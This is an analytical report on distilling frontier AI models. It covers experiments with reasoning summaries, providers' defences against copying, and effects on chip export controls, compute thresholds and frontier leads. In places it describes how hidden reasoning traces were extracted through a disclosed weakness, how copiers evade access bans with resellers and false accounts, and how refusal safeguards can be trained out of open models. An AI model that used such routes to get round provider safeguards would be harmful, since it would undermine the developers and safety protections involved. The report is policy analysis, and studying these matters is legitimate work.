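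| Training before reinforcement learning | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Summaries | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Full traces, after a second round of both steps | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| Summaries, after a second round of both steps | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

After one round, the student trained on summaries matched the one trained on full traces on the competition problems. It did worse on the easier GSM8K questions, scoring even below a model that had skipped distillation, but made up the loss in the second round. By then it trailed by about two points on the competition problems, so full traces may still help a developer that repeats the cycle, as DeepSeek did.

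Javaheri and colleagues then used summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They also had full traces from the Claude and GPT models, obtained through a weakness they had disclosed to the providers. Students trained from summaries again did about as well as students trained on the full traces. They made no such comparison for Gemini. In a control without the summaries, students did not improve on hard problems, which is good evidence that the useful information came from the teacher.

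The experiments were much smaller and narrower than frontier training. No student trained with reinforcement learning had more than 3 billion parameters, and every test was in mathematics. The result on summaries also depends on a single student model. Qwen students ended up at the same level whether they learned from full traces, summaries or neither, and two other models were too weak to use.

The traces were also short. Half of Claude's were under about 175 tokens in the main comparison, while the examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students averaged more than 5,000. A summary can preserve most of a 175-token trace, but it may lose much more of a long one. Javaheri and colleagues argue that summaries reveal useful information regardless of model size, but accept that nobody has yet shown whether larger models differ in a way that matters.

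If the result holds at scale, hiding traces mainly hurts copiers who stop at fine-tuning, such as university groups with a few hundred dollars. It would hurt the Chinese companies that American providers accuse of distillation less, because they already run reinforcement learning on their own models.

### Looking beyond the single response

Javaheri and colleagues think that defences applied to one response at a time are unlikely to work, even if they improve. A mathematician who wants a proof and a copier who wants to train a theorem-proving model can send the same request, and both need the steps. Leaving out some steps makes the copier work harder but also makes the mathematician's answer worse, and customers can switch to a competitor. Jiang reaches the same conclusion from the failure of paraphrasing. The argument is weaker for traces than for answers, because many users never read the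 trace. But a copier can do without the original trace if it has other text good enough to get the student model solving some harder problems, since reinforcement learning can then make the student reliable.

Javaheri and colleagues make an exception for narrow, dangerous fields, where a provider can refuse to answer at all. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block cybersecurity queries, and the paper cites an Anthropic report that these stopped a rival developer from using Fable to improve its own model's hacking skills. The safeguards also block honest security specialists, but Javaheri and colleagues consider that a reasonable trade in this field. Refusing would make no sense for coding or mathematics in general, which customers pay for and which the reported campaigns against Claude largely targeted.

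For everything else, they recommend looking for patterns across many related queries. A provider can't tell the purpose of a single request for a proof, but might be able to infer it from thousands of similar ones. This could also catch copiers who never collect a trace, such as those who have Claude grade their own model's answers. But it is hard to recognise related queries when they arrive through thousands of accounts in different places. Javaheri and colleagues conclude from public reports that providers probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic did catch MiniMax's campaign while it was running, but nobody has published a method that reliably blocks such queries as they come in.

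### What users and researchers lose

Customers pay for the hidden reasoning but cannot read it, which Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* calls "a frustrating detail". Hiding the reasoning also makes errors harder to fix. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes how developers had used Gemini's traces to find the faults behind wrong answers and in badly written prompts. One developer wrote on Google's forum that DeepSeek's R1, which shows its full trace, was now "more valuable to me than gemini". Google's staff conceded in the same thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging.

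Summaries can also be wrong, as OpenAI's early ones sometimes were, according to the news report *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). Apart from guarding against distillation, summaries reportedly keep models from revealing passwords and other secrets that appear in their reasoning.

Hiding the trace hurts outside researchers most. OpenAI's main argument for leaving the trace unaltered was that someone could check it for signs of manipulation, but only OpenAI can check it while it stays hidden. Researchers who want to read a model's full reasoning have to study open models such as R1 and hope their findings also apply to the stronger models whose traces they cannot see.

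## What distillation does to frontier leads and to limits on computing power

Compute governance is policy that influences AI through computing power. Its main tools are export controls on advanced chips and rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments find computing power a convenient target because chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make, whereas methods and trained models can be shared as files. The United States also has most of the world's AI computing power. Since 2022, 72% has gone there and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

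That advantage is worth less if developers with few chips can copy the models of developers with many. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer can buy a strong model's outputs without owning the chips that produced them.
2. Training on those outputs yields much of the strong model's ability for far less computing.
3. Providers cannot close off access to the outputs.
4. So chip controls and compute thresholds constrain followers less than governments intend, and the strongest developers' leads shrink.

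All three premises are at least partly true. How much follows from them depends mostly on how much computing power trailing developers save by distilling from a teacher model. The best public estimate is that the saving is smaller than their shortfall in computing power.

### Buying outputs instead of chips

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that some Chinese developers have more money than they can spend on chips because supply is short. Distillation appeals to them because querying an American model is one of the few other ways they can get more computing power. Lambert thinks evading an access ban is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

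In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, Moonshot and MiniMax together made about 16.4 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert estimates that these could have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. Lambert considers a set ten times larger very reasonable, so a developer could plausibly use this much text, and he thinks it could noticeably improve a model.

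Anthropic has not published the length of the exchanges, and Lambert's assumption may be too high. Single steps in agentic work are often short, and recent Claude models return a summary in place of the reasoning trace. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, which implies fewer than 8,000 per exchange. But even at 2,000 tokens per exchange, the two developers would have gathered 33 billion tokens, more than Olmo 3's set. A more serious problem, which Lambert also raises, is that text from a particular teacher sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so collecting a lot of text does not guarantee a large improvement.

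Anthropic argues that this strengthens the case for export controls, because large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. But a rough calculation suggests that this isn't true of the imitation step. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter that the model uses on that token. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so training a similar model on 150 to 400 billion tokens would take 3.3 × 10^22 to 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI puts R1's total training at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so training on all those tokens would add only about 1% or 2% to that total.

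Anthropic's argument is stronger for the rest of the process. The developer needs chips to train its base model before distillation and to run reinforcement learning afterwards, and it needs more to serve the finished model to customers. Distillation reduces the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability, but a developer with plenty of chips can still do more with the same outputs. The American government evidently still thinks chips matter, since it announced further limits on China's access to them on 16 November, as AsiaOne reported.

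### How much computing a teacher saves

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis. A technique offsets that gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms do, because the leaders have at least as much talent and more chips for experiments. Copying published ideas helps both sides. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps followers more, because the leader has no stronger rival to copy.

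Distillation appears to save far more compute on narrow skills than across broad sets of tests. Comparing models distilled from R1 with ordinary models, Epoch AI finds that distillation substituted for several times the initial training compute on GPQA Diamond and multiple orders of magnitude on mathematics. On broad sets of tests, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

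Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that a follower could get very close to broad frontier ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. A threefold saving would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computing power to about 3.3-fold, and a fivefold saving would shrink it to twofold. Either would make chip controls much less effective without cancelling them. Epoch AI admits that its evidence is thin. One comparison concerns the amount of data and another the size of the model, and neither converts neatly into computing power.

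Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), he describes imitation as the start of a long process in which reinforcement learning now supplies a much larger share of the gains. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts, which a developer cannot buy from Anthropic. R1-Zero had already shown that the method can work without a teacher's traces. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. The OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have had great difficulty updating their recipes to use stronger models, and a smaller model often works better. Lambert still expects distillation to help a lot when a developer enters a field where its model can solve almost nothing, such as research-level physics problems, on which American models are far ahead.

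American officials, by contrast, say distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. The best argument for their position is that copiers take more than traces. According to Anthropic, they also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used it to grade answers. Lambert dismisses the grading as small in scale, and thinks the strongest models are too expensive for that job anyway. But he also writes that getting good prompts, especially ones with environments in which a model can practise, is often the hardest part of the work. A teacher model that supplied them would speed up the stage he considers most important. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this would help, so his case against the value of copied traces is stronger than his case against copied tasks.

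### Whether providers can close off access

Technical defences do little against a determined copier, and resellers replace banned accounts within hours. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that distillation is almost impossible to stop completely when access is so widely distributed, and he expects limits on chip sales to achieve far more. A provider could stop selling API access and offer its models only inside its own products, but Lambert doubts any leading developer will do this soon because the API is a basic part of the business.

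It is less clear that closing access would do lasting damage. The writer of the newsletter Interconnected visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026 and came away thinking they distil mainly because they lack good data. American developers buy tasks and worked solutions from companies such as Scale and Mercor, which pay specialists to write them, and China has no comparable industry. On this account, losing access would set back independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax until someone built such an industry, which is much easier than building advanced chip-making machines. Developers inside large technology companies would suffer less because they can use their parent companies' data.

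That division between independents and large companies fits the February accusations better than the later ones, because Anthropic has since attributed by far the largest campaign to Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data. Still, companies could pay experts instead of querying Claude. That is slower and more expensive, so an effective ban would raise the followers' costs but probably wouldn't stop them.

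### Rules triggered by training compute

Export controls limit which chips a developer can get. Compute thresholds use the size of a training run as a sign that a model may be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing the models and reporting serious incidents.

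Whether the rule applies to a distilled model depends on what counts as training. The Act's preamble includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, which would seem to cover a teacher's outputs. Including them makes little difference, because generating text takes only about two operations per token for each parameter in use. If a developer collected 400 billion tokens from a teacher ten times the size of R1, generating them would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. The computing used to train the teacher could push a student over the threshold, but the preamble does not mention it, and the student's developer would rarely know the figure.

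Models close to the frontier already fall below the threshold. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. The original 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 126, but its estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP puts it above the threshold.

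Distillation may explain some of K2.5's efficiency, but better data and algorithms also make models more efficient. Any fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on benchmark results among other criteria, so distilled models do not escape the law entirely. But officials then have to find and assess each model themselves, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

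### How far ahead the leaders are

Several groups have measured the frontier lead as the time since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the lead in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), and so did Epoch AI, in a comparison that Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*.

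| Source | Test | Followers | Behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General (ECI) | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | General (ECI) | Chinese models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
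| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

An open model's lag behind the frontier depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no better open model had appeared. SCSP gives Kimi K3 158 ECI points and Claude Fable 5 163. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so that 5-point gap equals a little over four months. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174.

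The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, across 17 benchmarks in all. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially likely to do well on particular benchmarks and less well elsewhere. Raschka adds that the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. Both points suggest that the real lead is longer than the shortest figures in the table.

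A short lead does not show that distillation shortened it. SCSP concedes that benchmark data cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering. Chinese developers may also have more chips than the controls are meant to allow. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior American official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Leads were also short before there were reasoning models to distil. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, closer than R1 (130 days) or Kimi K3 (95 days) at release. Meta had plenty of chips, so its example is weak evidence about China, but it shows that a lag of a few months can have other causes.

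The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on K3 as a teacher model.

A better test would be to cut off a developer's access. Something like this may have happened in 2026. After American providers tightened their defences, Chinese developers released no flagship model from late July until 24 October, and some commentators took this as a sign that they depended on copying. Then Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on another Artificial Analysis index. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on the Chinese news site ifeng, calls it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. The launch counts against the strongest version of that idea, but outsiders do not know whether Moonshot had lost access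 or how much it had already collected, and three months without a flagship is too short to prove much either way.

### Safeguards, withheld models and returns on research

Anthropic warns that models made by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student learns only from the text it sees, and someone collecting useful answers has little reason to include refusals. Direct evidence is scarce. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. But this may be because Z.ai did not train the model to refuse. Moonshot, by contrast, deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*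 (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

Safeguards depend on what the student model's developer does after copying, and anyone can later train them out of an open-weight model. The abilities these safeguards are meant to restrict are already substantial. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western security agencies that keeping such abilities out of malicious hands is no longer possible. That seems right over a year or two, but a six-month lead at the frontier still gives defenders time to find and fix flaws first.

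Developers could protect that lead by keeping their strongest models for themselves or a few chosen customers. They already use some internal models to generate training data. Withholding more of them would keep copiers from training on their outputs, but developers would lose sales, and outside researchers and governments would know less about what the strongest models can do. Measurements of the lead would also become less accurate, since followers would seem to catch up with the public frontier while falling further behind the private one.

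Interconnected's writer suggests that tolerating some distillation might help to keep a rival behind, because a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher. "Never" is too strong, since Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet once overtook Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. But according to AsiaOne, the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers cautioned that relying too heavily on distillation could still stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

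Just Security also warns that copying undermines the incentive to invest in frontier research. American developers spend billions on training and try to recover the money from subscriptions and API fees, which is harder if a rival soon gives away something similar. So far, investment shows no sign of declining. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. A cheap open model three months behind the frontier would push prices down however its developer had made it, so stopping distillation would relieve this pressure only as far as it lengthened the lead.

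### Sanctions, bills and customer checks

Unlike the House bill on freezing copiers' assets, Just Security's proposal starts with existing powers, because new laws take time. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. Exports to them would then need licences, which would normally be refused. If the three developers carried on copying, the government would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing for training and, as a last step, block their assets.

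The early steps in this plan restrict access to chips and rented computing, so they use limits on computing power to punish distillation, which supposedly defeats those limits. They would hurt the companies only if the companies still needed American computing, which the evidence on reinforcement learning suggests they do. Just Security accepts that an Entity List designation alone would not cover cloud rentals or data centres in Southeast Asia, and that Chinese companies on the list have sometimes set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

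Providers can also check their customers more carefully. Anthropic says it has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up false accounts. Such checks don't stop a reseller from passing them and then selling access to someone else.

Broader rules could apply to many people besides the accused companies. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, recommended that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of a provider's terms. Lambert says that American academics and open-model builders also train on text from models they do not own. They used to worry about providers' terms, but relaxed during 2024 because no provider had acted against a small developer. A criminal law would give them, including university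 groups like the one that trained s1 on Gemini's traces, good reason to worry again. A law against false accounts and disguised access would cover most of what Anthropic has reported without affecting those groups.
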